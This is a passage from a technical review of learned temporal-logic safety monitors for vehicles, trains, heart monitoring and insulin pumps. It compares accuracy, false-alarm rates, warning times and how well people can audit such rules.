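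Quivr starts from two examples of the pattern and ten counterexamples. It keeps every query that fits them, then asks the user to label the trajectory on which those queries disagree most. Each answer eliminates some queries. After 25 answers, the median F1 score was above 0.9 on 15 of 17 tasks. (F1 combines the share of matches that are correct with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.) Ten of the tasks used traffic video from Tokyo and Warsaw. The queries for those ten could use information about the lanes and a second car, which the Lyft traces lack.

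One of the two failures was the task closest to a hazard, in which a car turns into a lane that another car is using. Its score fell from 0.60 with the first 12 examples to 0.18 after 25 more. The search's limit of three building blocks can't fully explain the failure. The intended query has four blocks, but so do three other traffic queries, and the program found shorter substitutes for those that scored 1.00.

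Mell and colleagues wrote a query by hand for each traffic task and used its output as the labels, so a score of 1.00 means that Quivr reproduced that query. The scores do not measure safety. They also trained on the first half of each video and tested on the second, so it is unclear how well a query would work at another junction. A query may also be too slow for live use. The one for cars driving close together requires them to stay close for at least five seconds, and they could collide before then.

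### Warnings on real driving logs

Several recent monitors have false-alarm rates and warning times measured in real driving. These monitors are statistical classifiers or risk scores, not learned STL rules, so their results show how hard the task is but not how well a readable rule would perform.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests a monitor that detects when a planner's intended path would hit something, using nuScenes, a dataset of city driving. The monitor detected 34% to 54% of these cases, depending on the planner, with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds.

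Other monitors are designed to predict when control will pass between the driver and the automation. *BATON* (2026) tested classifiers on drivers who were not in the training data, whereas the heart rules were not tested on new people. At one false alarm per driving hour, the best classifiers caught 7%, 28% and 2% of the transitions in three versions of the task. The median warning was two to three seconds, and the test allowed a maximum of three.

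The alarm in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) caught 102 of 308 takeovers (33%) and gave a false alarm in 2.3% of the recording windows without a takeover. The median warning was one second, less than the 2.5 seconds a car travelling at 20 m/s needs to stop when braking hard at 8 m/s². A more sensitive setting caught 57% of takeovers, with a false-alarm rate of 5.3% per short interval and 10.0% per window. Neither rate gives the number of false alarms per hour, which is what a driver would notice.

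A simple, readable rule can also give less warning than a learned monitor. Time-to-collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, and an engineer could write a limit on it as a one-line STL rule. *EvoEye* (2026) uses simulation to improve a learned monitor. In its tests, with both methods set to a target false-positive rate of 5%, time-to-collision gave an average warning of 1.2 to 1.3 seconds and the learned monitor gave 2.3 to 2.5 seconds. Each average includes only the collisions that the method detected.

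*REACT* (2025) reports a collision-warning system with no false alarms and no misses, but in only 16 trials. Even if all 16 had been dangerous, a system that misses 17% of hazards would have a 5% chance of missing none. The 50 minutes of driving in the nuScenes test are also too short to measure a false-alarm rate of one per hour. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that, a developer would need about three hours of driving without a false alarm.

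## What a person can check by reading a rule

A person can put a rule into plain English and still not know whether it would make a safe monitor. The heart rule G(hr_diff < 5.80) is easy to translate, since G means "always": the heart rate never rises by 5.80 or more in one step. Predicting what the rule permits is harder, because the reader has to think of particular patients. For example, one early beat in a healthy heart breaks the rule, while fibrillation with a steady pulse satisfies it. An auditor starts from the harm and asks which patients with dangerous fibrillation could satisfy the rule, how many of them there are, and whether an alarm would come in time to help the others.

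### What an audit requires

The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles show what an official audit involves. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a manufacturer must supply or open for inspection, among other things:

- a list of every variable the system senses, with its working range and its effect on the system's behaviour
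- a list of the parameters that the system monitors, and the warning that follows each type of failure
- a hazard analysis in both directions, from each possible hazard to the design and from the design to possible hazards
- validation plans and results, with acceptance criteria, to show that the vehicle adds no risk compared with manual driving

The authority makes spot checks to see whether the safety argument is logical and whether the manufacturer has implemented it. It then tests selected functions on a track and checks the vehicle's behaviour in real driving. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended these rules, and the list above follows the 2022 text.

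The regulation doesn't cover trains or heart monitors, but its questions make sense for them too. The train rule G(v < 34.3) states the monitored variable and its limit, which saves work on the first two items. The hazard analysis also requires facts about the line and the sensor that aren't in the formula. An engineer might start with a hazard, such as derailment on a curve that is safe only below 20 m/s, and find that a train taking the curve at 30 m/s sets off no alarm. The engineer might also start with the design and ask what happens if the speed sensor freezes at 25 m/s. The rule would then always hold, however fast the train went.

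A similar regulation may soon apply more widely. The United Nations (2026) circulated a draft on automated driving to the countries concerned on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers will need audited safety management systems that cover a driving system's full life cycle. An auditor of a learned rule would then presumably ask how the developer chose the training traces and who decides when to relearn the rule.

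### The case for readable rules

People who favour learned formulas argue that each number in a formula has a meaning, whereas a neural network contains thousands of numbers that mean nothing on their own. In G(v < 34.3), for example, 34.3 is a speed, and an engineer can dispute it. Mohammadinejad and colleagues add that shorter formulas are easier for people to interpret, and that earlier learners tended to produce long ones. Fronda and Abbas suggest that old machines contain a great deal of knowledge their designers never wrote down, and that a learned formula could make some of it explicit for the people who design the next version.

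The best evidence that these rules are readable comes from a case where learning failed. FERNN's search stalled on the heart recordings and returned bounds of 571 and −25.751 beats per minute, and Fronda and Abbas saw from these numbers that the rule was useless. They could not have seen the same fault in the weights of a conventional network. A short program could also catch it by comparing every bound with the variable's working range on the auditor's list.

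The numbers in a rule are not always clear. The enumerative method's rule for recognising active people is G[0, 49](stdx > −0.6544), where Mohammadinejad and colleagues describe stdx as a standard deviation. A standard deviation can't be negative, so a careful reader would immediately reject the rule, although it made no errors. The bound makes sense only if someone rescaled the signal first. The time window also has no stated unit. It can't be 49 seconds, because the recordings last ten seconds. If the unit is raw samples, the rule covers only the first second.

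In another of their experiments, a robot sometimes hits something while moving a part. The learned rule is G[0, 4](F_z ≥ 0), a condition on the force along the z axis, but the discussion attributes the result to a different signal, F_x. A reader can see this mismatch but can't tell which signal is right. An engineer who wanted to use the rule would have to try both on the recordings.

### Experiments with readers

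For years hardly anyone tested whether people could use such rules. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, searched a decade of research on temporal logic for claims that its formulas are interpretable, explainable or transparent. They found 25 relevant papers, none of which had anyone but its own authors interpret the formulas. Only three cited research on people to support their approach. They also mention the paper on the enumerative method as an example of the general assumption that such formulas are interpretable.

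They then ran an experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants looked at a game of capture the flag on a grid. Blue wins by reaching a flag and carrying it home without meeting a red player, and the red players stand still. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with an STL rule that limited how blue could move. For each position, participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the rule would win, whether some plan that satisfied it could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

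On average, participants answered 13.6 of the 30 questions correctly, or 45%. Guessing at random among the three answers would give about 10. But half of the rules in the experiment were valid, so a participant who approved every rule without reading it would have scored about 15.

Participants judged rules valid more often than not, even when the rules allowed blue to lose. The effect was large for both valid and invalid rules. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This is a problem for safety audits, which are meant to find the plan that loses.

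In each case, some participants saw the raw formula, some an indented English version and some a decision tree. They tended to prefer the English, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. Complexity had no significant effect either, although the rules ranged from 17 to 49 symbols and there was a slight trend towards more errors on the harder ones. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were very confident even when they were wrong, and no less so than when they were right.

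In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied where people go wrong with linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of STL without numbers. They did so after two of them attended a talk whose introduction to the logic contained a mistake that no one there noticed. Over two years, they surveyed three groups of students and 29 researchers, with separate questions on translating formulas into English, translating English into formulas, and deciding whether a given trace satisfies a formula. People made the most errors when writing formulas. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, they did fairly well at turning formulas into English, though some overlooked an "always" or "eventually" or added one that was not there.

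Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the trace questions. Participants gave significantly more right answers than wrong ones in every round, both for traces that satisfied the formula and for traces that broke it, except for the traces that broke it in one round. This fits their own finding that people recognise a match more easily than a failure, although the evidence is limited and those participants did much better overall.

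Practice might help. In a later experiment by the same researchers, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) asked 55 people to judge ten rules each, this time with only two possible answers, approve or reject. To win, Blue had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming next to a red player. One group just answered. The other two had to give three winning routes that satisfied the rule before they could approve it, or one losing route before they could reject it. In one of these two groups, a monitor also checked each route and refused it if it broke the rule.

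| Group | Accuracy | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 20 |
| Routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 |
| Routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. The groups were small, and from the published averages and spreads, the true effect of routes with feedback could be anywhere from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 16. The experiment shows that one session of this kind of practice doesn't make most people reliable auditors, but it doesn't show that the practice is useless.

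In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes participants drew broke the rule they were supposed to satisfy. When a rule was unsafe, participants who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They understood the rule well enough to find winning routes, and approved it because of them. Three good runs can't show that a rule forbids all the bad ones. It is better to look for a bad run that the rule allows, since one is enough to reject it. One participant described doing this by imagining that the robot was suicidal and trying to get caught.

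The bias towards approval seen earlier was not significant in this experiment, and familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference. The question with the lowest score, 32%, contained a "not", but other questions with a "not" had ordinary scores, so Hurley and colleagues draw no conclusion from it.

People do better on simpler tasks. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports that people with no training in logic could use a query tool, ASQ-IT, to ask temporal-logic questions about a simulated driver, and that they understood the output. Some confused "behind" with "in front of", and some ignored the conditions on what happens between the start and the end of a trace. Their task was also closer to translation than to an audit, because they were asking about behaviour and looking at examples.

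### Are the experiments a fair test?

A defender of readable rules can object that the participants' task was much harder than checking a speed limit. The rules in the second experiment had 43 to 97 symbols, while the speed limit G(v < 34.3) has about half a dozen. Most participants were members of the public who first saw the game, the logic and the task in the same session, whereas a railway engineer has years of experience with trains and could spend a week on one formula. Hurley and colleagues note that their task is unusually demanding because a person has to foresee every consequence of a rule.

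The objection is right about translation, since no experiment is needed to show that an engineer can read G(v < 34.3). It is weaker for an audit, because the auditor, like the players, has to judge whether a run could satisfy the rule and still end badly. The players had a map that showed every hazard. An auditor of the train rule has to supply that information, including the curves, the gradients and the other trains, and a shorter formula doesn't make that easier.

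Not all learned rules are short. The decision tree for the harbour problem combined six questions, each with its own operator, window and bound. Written out in full, the tree is about as long as the rules Hurley and colleagues used.

### Printed rules that differ from their descriptions

The people who learn these rules from data also misread or misprint them. Several published formulas don't match the text around them, and a reader can check each one by hand.

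FERNN's length-6 heart rule is the clearest case:

¬(F(hr ≤ 571.061) ∧ F F(hr ≥ −25.751))

Fronda and Abbas explain that this essentially requires the heart rate to be between −25 and 571. To see what it really requires, move the "not" inwards. By De Morgan's law, "not (A and B)" is "(not A) or (not B)". "Not eventually p" is "always not p", and the doubled F is the same as one. The result is

G(hr > 571.061) ∨ G(hr < −25.751)

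so the heart rate must always be above 571 or always be below −25.751. This is nearly the opposite of the explanation. For a patient whose rate varies between 60 and 75, the two "eventually" parts have robustness 511.061 and 100.751, so the whole rule has −100.751. As printed, it flags every living patient. A monitor built from the English explanation would never flag anyone.

The explanation may be closer than the formula to what the network learned. On the same test set, the error rates of a rule that accepts every trace and a rule that flags every trace must add up to 1. FERNN's other failed heart rule, F(hr_diff ≤ 71.0), accepts practically every trace and has an error of 0.47. The length-6 rule, which as written flags practically every trace, should then have an error of about 0.53, but Fronda and Abbas report 0.47 for it too. Either the two networks had different test sets, or the outer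 "not" doesn't belong in the formula.

The improved length-5 rule, ¬(G¬(hr_diff ≥ −71.33) ∧ G(hr_diff ≤ 5.40)), probably has a misplaced bracket. As printed, it reduces to F(hr_diff ≥ −71.33), because a change that is always below −71.33 is also always below 5.40. If the heart rate jumps by 30 in one step, the printed rule accepts the trace but the repaired rule flags it.

Both problems involve a "not", and the way FERNN works may explain why. The printed formulas have lengths of 6 and 5 only if "not" isn't counted. The negations therefore probably come from choice blocks whose selected weight is −1, and whoever writes down the rule has to put each minus sign in the right place.

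Mohammadinejad and colleagues also print the train's speed limit with the inequality reversed, as G[0, 100](x > 34.2579), where x is the speed. Their train cruises at 25 m/s, so every normal run would break this rule at the first speed reading. Their plot shows the bound as an upper limit, and the reported test error of 0.04 makes sense only if the bound is an upper limit. Fronda and Abbas cite the rule with ≤, but one of their own tables lists G(v ≥ 39.8) and G(v ≥ 34.2) for the train. Their text and another table have G¬(v > 39.8) and G¬(v > 34.2), so the first table probably omits the "not" by mistake.

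These are almost certainly typing errors, and they don't affect the experiments, which ran on code. But they would matter to someone who built a monitor from the paper. With the comparison reversed, a monitor that checked each reading separately would sound the alarm at 25 m/s but not at 40 m/s.

In each case the formula looks normal by itself. A reader can find the error by comparing the formula with another fact, such as the range of human heart rates, the reported error rate or the train's cruising speed. An auditor who receives only the rule is much less likely to notice the error.

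An English explanation beside the rule doesn't remove the problem. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes that a language model explain each formula it writes, part by part, so that non-specialists can check it. It also discusses a tool that draws a formula as a timeline. These aids could make a long rule easier to follow, but many readers would have read the explanation "between −25 and 571" and skipped the formula.

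### Solvers and test traces

Some of this checking suits a computer better than a person. Once a rule's numbers are filled in and the trace has a fixed number of samples, the rule is a finite combination of comparisons. A solver, which is a program that finds values meeting a set of conditions or proves that none exist, can then in principle do the check.

For the length-6 heart rule, an engineer could limit the heart rate to between 20 and 300 and ask a solver for any trace that satisfies the rule. The solver would find none. For the lattice method's train rule, G[1, 50.5)(v > 24.7) → G[50.5, 101)(v < 34.7), the engineer could ask for a run that satisfies the rule but exceeds 45 m/s. The solver might return one in which the train slows to 24 m/s after two seconds and is travelling at 60 m/s a minute later. A person could easily miss that the rule allows this, since the rule looks like a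 speed limit.

Before a solver can check a rule against a requirement, someone has to write the requirement as a formula. This is easy for "never exceed 45 m/s", but for complicated requirements it is the step where Greenman and colleagues saw the most errors. If the formula is wrong, the solver will check the rule against the wrong requirement.

Test traces avoid this difficulty because an expert can judge an example without writing any logic. The learner in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) finds a trace that its current formula classifies differently from another formula that fits the user's answers so far, then asks the user whether that trace is acceptable. In one example, the formula requires a delivery at some point after every pickup. The learner shows a trace with two pickups in a row and then a delivery, the user rejects it, and the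 learner has to change the formula. For the train, an engineer could choose between the limits of 34.3 and 39.8 m/s by judging a run that peaks at 37 m/s.

Hurley and colleagues suggest generating traces that only just satisfy a rule. For G(v < 34.3), one such trace would be a train travelling at 34.2 m/s for the whole run. An engineer who knows about the curve with a 20 m/s limit would object to this trace at once, but might not have thought of the curve when reading the formula. Siu and colleagues also propose showing people several rules and asking which one is valid, which would make it harder to approve a rule by default. Neither group has tested these ideas yet.

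The table shows which checks are likely to find which faults.

| Fault | Reading | Solver | Test traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound outside the sensor's range | yes | yes, given the range | yes |
| Reversed inequality | yes, if the reader knows the normal values | yes, given those values | yes, with one normal trace |
| Misplaced "not" or bracket | often missed | yes, given the intended meaning | yes, if the versions disagree on a trace |
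| Loophole in a longer rule | often missed | yes, given the requirement | only if a trace goes through it |
| Rule and sensor use different units | only if both state them | no | yes, with data from the real sensor |
| Variable unrelated to the hazard | yes, for an expert | no | only if the traces contain the hazard |
| High error on new patients | no | no | only with new patients |

Reading is most useful for faults that an expert can recognise from a variable or a single number. It is less dependable for faults that depend on how several operators combine, which is where a solver does best. Some faults can pass all three checks. If a technician labelled a run with weak brakes as normal, the bound will be too high, and the rule, the requirement and the test traces may all be consistent. A frozen speed sensor also passes unless someone included one in the test traces, because a steady 25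 m/s is a valid trace.

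## Expert-written rules with learned thresholds in insulin pumps

A learning program that chooses its own variables and operators can learn a rule about the wrong thing, and a better bound won't fix it. In Zhou and colleagues' 2021 design for insulin pumps, people write the structure of every rule, and the program learns only the bounds from data. The people work from a hazard analysis, which starts with the ways a patient could be harmed and traces them back to the pump commands that could cause them.

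### The artificial pancreas

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas stops making insulin, the hormone that lets the body absorb glucose from the blood. An artificial pancreas supplies the insulin instead. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, a controller (often a phone app) works out a dose, and a pump injects it.

Zhou and colleagues treat too much insulin and too little as separate hazards. Too much lowers glucose, and levels below 70 mg/dL can lead to seizures, loss of consciousness and death. Too little lets glucose rise, and levels above 180 mg/dL damage tissue over the years and can kill in extreme cases.

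A glucose reading alone doesn't show whether an insulin dose is safe. Venugopalan, Vijavanand and colleagues explain in *GlucOS* (2024) that injected insulin can take up to six hours to act fully and can't be removed. The controller uses past doses to estimate the "insulin on board", which is the insulin in the body that has yet to act. A patient at 130 mg/dL with five units on board may be heading for a seizure, while the glucose of a patient at the same level with none on board drifts upwards.

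The monitor sits between the controller and the pump. It receives the glucose readings and the controller's commands, and it can replace a bad command before the pump carries it out, whether the command came from a software bug or an attacker.

### From a hazard to a rule

The method follows an accident model called STAMP, which treats safety as a matter of keeping a system's behaviour within constraints that depend on its current state. The analysts take four steps:

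1. With clinicians' help, name the accidents and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Choose the variables that matter. For the pump, these are glucose, insulin on board, and the rate at which each is changing.
3. List the combinations of ranges of these variables with the four possible commands: decrease, increase, stop or keep the insulin.
4. Mark the combinations that could end in a hazard. Each becomes a rule, with its bound left blank.

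For the artificial pancreas, this produced twelve rules. The first is

G((BG > T ∧ BG′ > 0 ∧ IOB′ < 0 ∧ IOB < β₁) → ¬decrease)

where BG is blood glucose, T the patient's target, IOB the insulin on board, and a prime marks a rate of change. Read aloud: at every moment, if glucose is above target and rising, and the insulin on board is below β₁ and falling, the controller must not decrease the insulin. Only β₁ comes from the data.

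Suppose β₁ is 1.5 units and the patient's target is 120 mg/dL. The monitor would check one moment as follows:

| Part of the rule | Current state | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose is above target | 190 mg/dL | yes |
| Glucose is rising | 184 five minutes ago | yes |
| Insulin on board is falling | 0.8 units, down from 1.0 | yes |
| Insulin on board is below β₁ | 0.8 < 1.5 | yes |
| The command decreases insulin | from 1.0 to 0.5 units an hour | yes |

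The command breaks the rule, and the monitor warns of too little insulin. With three units on board, the same command would pass, because that insulin may bring the glucose down by itself. It would also pass if β₁ were 0.6, so whether the patient gets a warning can depend on this bound.

Each rule corresponds to one of the two hazards, so an alarm also shows which way to correct the dose. Zhou and colleagues compared the rules with neural networks and a decision tree, which at first reported only "safe" or "unsafe". When retrained to name the hazard as well, these models missed at least 14.3% more.

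### Fitting the bounds to faulty runs

The program fits each bound to hazardous runs with the exponential tightness loss described earlier. Suppose that in three runs, a hazard followed after the controller decreased insulin under the first rule's conditions, with 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4 units of insulin on board. The fit puts β₁ at about 1.5, just above the largest value. The pump bounds have to cover every hazardous training run, whereas the enumerative method's train limit had to accept every normal one. False alarms don't affect the fit.

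Pumps in use rarely produce hazardous runs, so Zhou and colleagues simulate them by corrupting the controller's variables. They set the insulin rate to zero or to its maximum, freeze a reading, or add an error to it. These faulty runs are important because, when the bounds were learned from fault-free data, the monitor warned ahead of the hazard only 88.3% of the time and gave no alarm in 9% of hazardous cases.

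The monitor is harder to fit to a real person because nobody can overdose a patient to collect training data. Zhou and colleagues suggest using several days of data from a simulation or from the patient's own pump. The pump's data would contain few faults, if any, so good thresholds probably require a simulation that responds to insulin as the patient does.

### The simulated test

The test used two simulators with ten patient profiles each. Glucosym, whose profiles come from ten real adults, ran with OpenAPS, an open-source controller. The UVA-Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for testing before clinical trials, ran with a simpler controller. Each patient profile went through 882 runs with an injected fault, or 8,820 runs per simulator. Each run covered 150 five-minute steps, or 12.5 hours, roughly the time from dinner to the next morning. About a third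 of the runs on Glucosym and about two fifths on UVA-Padova ended in a hazard.

The labels came from a formula for the medical risk of a glucose reading:

risk = 10 × (1.509 × ((ln BG)^1.084 − 5.381))²

The risk score is zero at about 112 mg/dL and rises on both sides, reaching about 7.7 at both 70 and 180. An hour counted as hazardous if its average risk was still growing and was above 5 on the low side or above 9 on the high side. For a steady reading, those limits correspond to about 77 and 187 mg/dL. The labels therefore measure something close to the harm itself, unlike the labels for the Lyft trips, which were based on shifted coordinates.

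The main score was F1, which for TP correct alarms, FP false alarms and FN missed hazards is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

With 80 correct alarms, 20 false alarms and 20 missed hazards, F1 is 160/200, or 0.8. F1 doesn't count safe readings that correctly trigger no alarm, so a monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0, however rare hazards are.

| Monitor | F1, Glucosym | F1, UVA-Padova |
|---|---|---|
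| Twelve rules, bounds not learned | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Twelve rules, learned bounds | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Medical guidelines | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Model-predictive | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Decision tree | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Plain neural network | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The first two monitors use the same rules, so the difference in their results comes from the bounds. On Glucosym, learning the bounds cut the share of missed hazards from 21% to under 1%. On UVA-Padova, it mainly cut false alarms, from 5% of safe readings to under 1%.

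The guideline monitor applies general limits, such as glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL and a fall of no more than 5 mg/dL between readings. It flagged 99% of safe readings on the UVA-Padova simulator, which adds sensor noise that may have repeatedly broken the rate-of-change limits. The model-predictive monitor predicts the next reading from equations for the body's glucose. It comes within 0.02 of the learned rules on UVA-Padova, so the case for the rules over this monitor depends more on how early they warn.

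These scores are for single readings, with the tolerance window mentioned earlier. Over whole runs, the learned rules' F1 fell to 0.83 on Glucosym and 0.87 on UVA-Padova, and they raised a false alarm in 12% and 10% of the hazard-free runs, respectively. At those rates, a patient would get a false alarm every eight to ten nights. The rate could be lower for a healthy pump, since even the hazard-free runs contained a fault, though a harmless one. A false alarm every week or so is far less than what causes alarm fatigue on a hospital ward, but it might make some people turn the monitor off.

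### Two hours' warning, half the hazards prevented

On average, the learned rules raised the alarm about two hours before the hazard, at least 1.6 hours earlier than the guideline and model-predictive monitors. A model-predictive monitor that looks one reading ahead can warn only shortly before a hazard. The decision tree and neural networks warned about 40 minutes earlier than the rules, but a monitor that raises many false alarms will often raise one long before any hazard.

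Zhou and colleagues then let four of the monitors adjust insulin delivery when they raised an alarm. A monitor stopped the pump if it predicted too much insulin and gave a fixed maximum dose if it predicted too little.

| Monitor | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve rules, learned bounds | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 40.3% | 227 |
| Plain neural network | 39.0% | 177 |
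| Model-predictive | 4.3% | 123 |

A new hazard arises when a false alarm makes the monitor replace a safe dose with a dangerous one. The decision tree warned earliest and caused the most new hazards.

The rules detected nearly every hazard but prevented only about half. This is partly because a pump can stop injecting insulin but can't remove what it has already injected or raise the patient's glucose. Someone who is awake can eat sugar, so the alarm may do more good than the automatic correction in an overdose. The correction also used a crude fixed dose, which Zhou and colleagues chose so that every monitor would respond the same way. Their design allows for doses that depend on the patient's state.

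### One patient's bounds on another

The same set of faults caused hazards in 6.7% of one Glucosym patient's runs and in 92.4% of another's, so a bound that suits the first patient could easily be wrong for the second. To test this, Zhou and colleagues learned one shared set of bounds from 70% of the patients, tested it on the rest, and compared it with bounds learned from each test patient's own runs.

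| Simulated patient | Missed, own bounds | Missed, shared bounds | Early warning, own bounds | Early warning, shared bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 22% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| H | 1% | 21% | 100% | 95.0% |
| J | 2% | 28% | 100% | 96.4% |

The shared bounds missed 21% to 28% of hazards. The early-warning figures look much better, probably because misses are counted per reading, while a single timely alarm counts as an early warning. False alarm rates were similar, at under 1% of readings either way.

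A pump monitor is meant for one person, so it is fair to test it on new runs from that person. This was a flaw in the heart experiment because its rule was supposed to work for patients who weren't in the training data. A pump patient who gains weight, falls ill or starts a new drug may respond to insulin differently, and someone then has to refit the bounds. The comparison also covers only three patients, all simulated.

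### What the rules leave out

No simulated patient ate or exercised during a run, although meals and exercise affect glucose most in daily life. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the sensor works correctly or that another program protects it. A sensor stuck at 190 mg/dL would give false readings to both the controller and the monitor.

They acknowledge that the monitor depends heavily on how complete the hazard analysis is. Their own table of rules has gaps that a reader can find by going through the combinations:

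- Every rule against too much insulin applies only when glucose is below the target or below a low bound. Suppose glucose is 200 mg/dL and falling, with eight units on board, and a fault makes the controller increase the dose. No rule forbids this. The monitor can object only after glucose has passed the target on its way down, when the extra insulin is already in the body.
- The rules against decreasing insulin all require glucose to be rising or falling. If it is flat at 250 mg/dL, the controller may decrease the insulin without breaking any of them.

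The analysts may have had reasons for these omissions, or the simulated faults may seldom have reached such states. An auditor should ask for the full list from step 3, with a reason for each unmarked combination. A rule found by a search program has no comparable list.

### Free-form learning on the same disease

In *A Logic-Based Learning Approach to Explore Diabetes Patient Behaviors* (2019), Lamp, Silvetti and colleagues let a program choose the structure of the rules as well as the thresholds. They applied the genetic learner of Nenzi and colleagues to about two months of recordings from each of 21 real patients, including glucose, insulin, meals, heart rate and steps. They cut the recordings into one-hour pieces and labelled each by the share of the hour in which glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL. They aimed to describe behaviour for clinicians, not to raise alarms, but the results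 show what expert-written structure prevents.

For the patients with the best control, the program learned G(cgm ≥ 70 ∧ cgm ≤ 180), where cgm is the glucose reading. The rule is accurate and readable, but it only restates Lamp and colleagues' own definition of the label.

In a more worrying case, the program linked one patient's bad glucose control to intense activity and a background insulin dose of 0.065 units or less, and Lamp and colleagues concluded that the patient needed more insulin. But the label "bad" covers both high and low glucose. If this patient's glucose was too low during exercise, more insulin would lower it further. The hazard analysis for the pump separates high from low glucose before any learning begins, so no rule can combine them.

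The learner also couldn't handle missing values, so Lamp and colleagues replaced them with zeros, which meant that a time with no finger-prick test became a glucose reading of zero. It couldn't compute rates of change, which ten of the twelve pump rules depend on.

The results support personal bounds. Many patients had rules of the same form, "x stays between α and β", but with different values of α and β. Rules that linked glucose or exercise to insulin could not be shared even within groups of about five patients with similar control.

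Having experts write the structure of the rules avoids two problems of free-form learning. The variables have a stated connection to the harm, and the program only fits a bound for each rule, so it does not need a search that may miss a good rule. The bounds still depend on which runs the developer recorded or simulated, and they can fail on a new patient. The experts' analysis may also miss a dangerous combination.

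### Rules inside a neural network

*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023), the same group's next system, combines the rules with neural networks. It again starts from a hazard analysis, but most of its rules state what to do instead of what to avoid. Under one rule, the controller must increase the insulin within a set time if glucose is above target and rising while insulin on board is low and falling.

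KnowSafe's networks predict glucose up to two hours ahead. If the prediction enters the unsafe range, a planning program searches for a path back to the target, and another network chooses the doses to follow it. Training penalizes that network whenever its dose conflicts with the rules.

KnowSafe brought the patient back to the target range in 92.8% of 6,545 simulated runs that had ended in a hazard. An engine with only the rules did so in 50.9%, and one with similar networks but no expert knowledge did so in 52.7%. Zhou and colleagues explain that a rule can require more insulin but doesn't specify how much, while a network gives an exact dose that may be wrong for the situation. KnowSafe raised false alarms in 5.4% of the 11,095 runs without a hazard, and these caused no new hazards.

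Despite the gain, an auditor can no longer rely on the rules to describe everything the engine may do, because a penalty in training discourages a network from breaking a rule but doesn't prevent it. A developer could restore the rules as a final check on each dose, a use Zhou and colleagues mention.

KnowSafe's glucose predictions were also tested on real patient data. Their typical error was 6.35 mg/dL on recordings from a clinical trial with 45 people and 7.69 mg/dL on a large collection donated by users of open-source pumps. The hazard predictions could not be tested this way because such recordings rarely contain hazards, and testing the corrections would mean giving doses to real people during a fault. Neither paper therefore shows how many hazards the rules would catch in real patients.

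### A hand-set bound on a real person

Venugopalan and colleagues argue that simulation alone isn't enough, and cite both pump papers as examples. One person had used their system, GlucOS, to deliver insulin with a real pump since November 2023, and for two months six students with diabetes used only its alerts.

GlucOS contains a rule much like those in the hazard analysis, but people took its bound from clinical studies. It compares the actual change in glucose with the change it predicts. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than predicted, the system stops delivering insulin until the difference shrinks. If the difference lasts more than two hours, the system alerts the user and hands over control.

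Over 90 days, Bob broke the bound about 1,600 times, or roughly 18 times a day, and was in violation 9.0% of the time. An alarm each time would have been unbearable, but the longest violation lasted 65 minutes, so the system never had to hand over control. Bob and the researchers looked closely at one week and found five violations of half an hour or longer, all during exercise. Exercise uses up glucose without insulin, so a pause was a sensible response and these were not really false alarms. They do show how much a simulation without exercise leaves out.

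The students' alerts fit a straight line to the last 20 minutes of glucose readings and extend it 15 minutes ahead. If the readings are 96, 92, 88, 84 and 80 mg/dL, the line reaches 68 in 15 minutes and the phone warns of low glucose. The students' time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, but there was no comparison group, and some of the drop may come from the extra attention of being in a study. Five of the six students changed the alert settings. Letting users adjust the settings is another way to get patient-specific bounds, and it accounts for how many alarms a person will put up with, which the loss functions in the pump papers leave out.

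Venugopalan and colleagues also used a proof tool to check the code that delivers insulin and found nine bugs. The core algorithms were correct, but there were bugs in places such as the user settings, which affected the algorithms in subtle ways. So someone who audits a rule and its bound would also want to know how the bound gets into the running program.

### Rules about total time

Doctors also judge glucose control by the total time a patient's glucose is too high or too low in a day, and ordinary STL handles such totals badly. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds an operator for them. The formula C^τ[a, b] φ means that φ holds for a total of at least τ within the window [a, b], whether or not that time is continuous.

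Suppose a cumulative rule allows less than 15 minutes in total above 180 mg/dL in any half hour, and six readings taken five minutes apart are 190, 170, 200, 160, 185 and 150. The simpler rule "always at most 180" fails at the first reading. A rule against 15 consecutive minutes above 180 does not fail, because no two high readings are adjacent. The cumulative rule fails because the three high readings add up to 15 minutes.

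The operator sorts the margins above 180 (20, 10, 5, −10, −20 and −30) and takes the third largest, 5, because three readings make up the 15 minutes. The rule forbids that total, so its robustness is the negative of this value, −5. If every reading were slightly more than 5 mg/dL lower, the patient would satisfy the rule.

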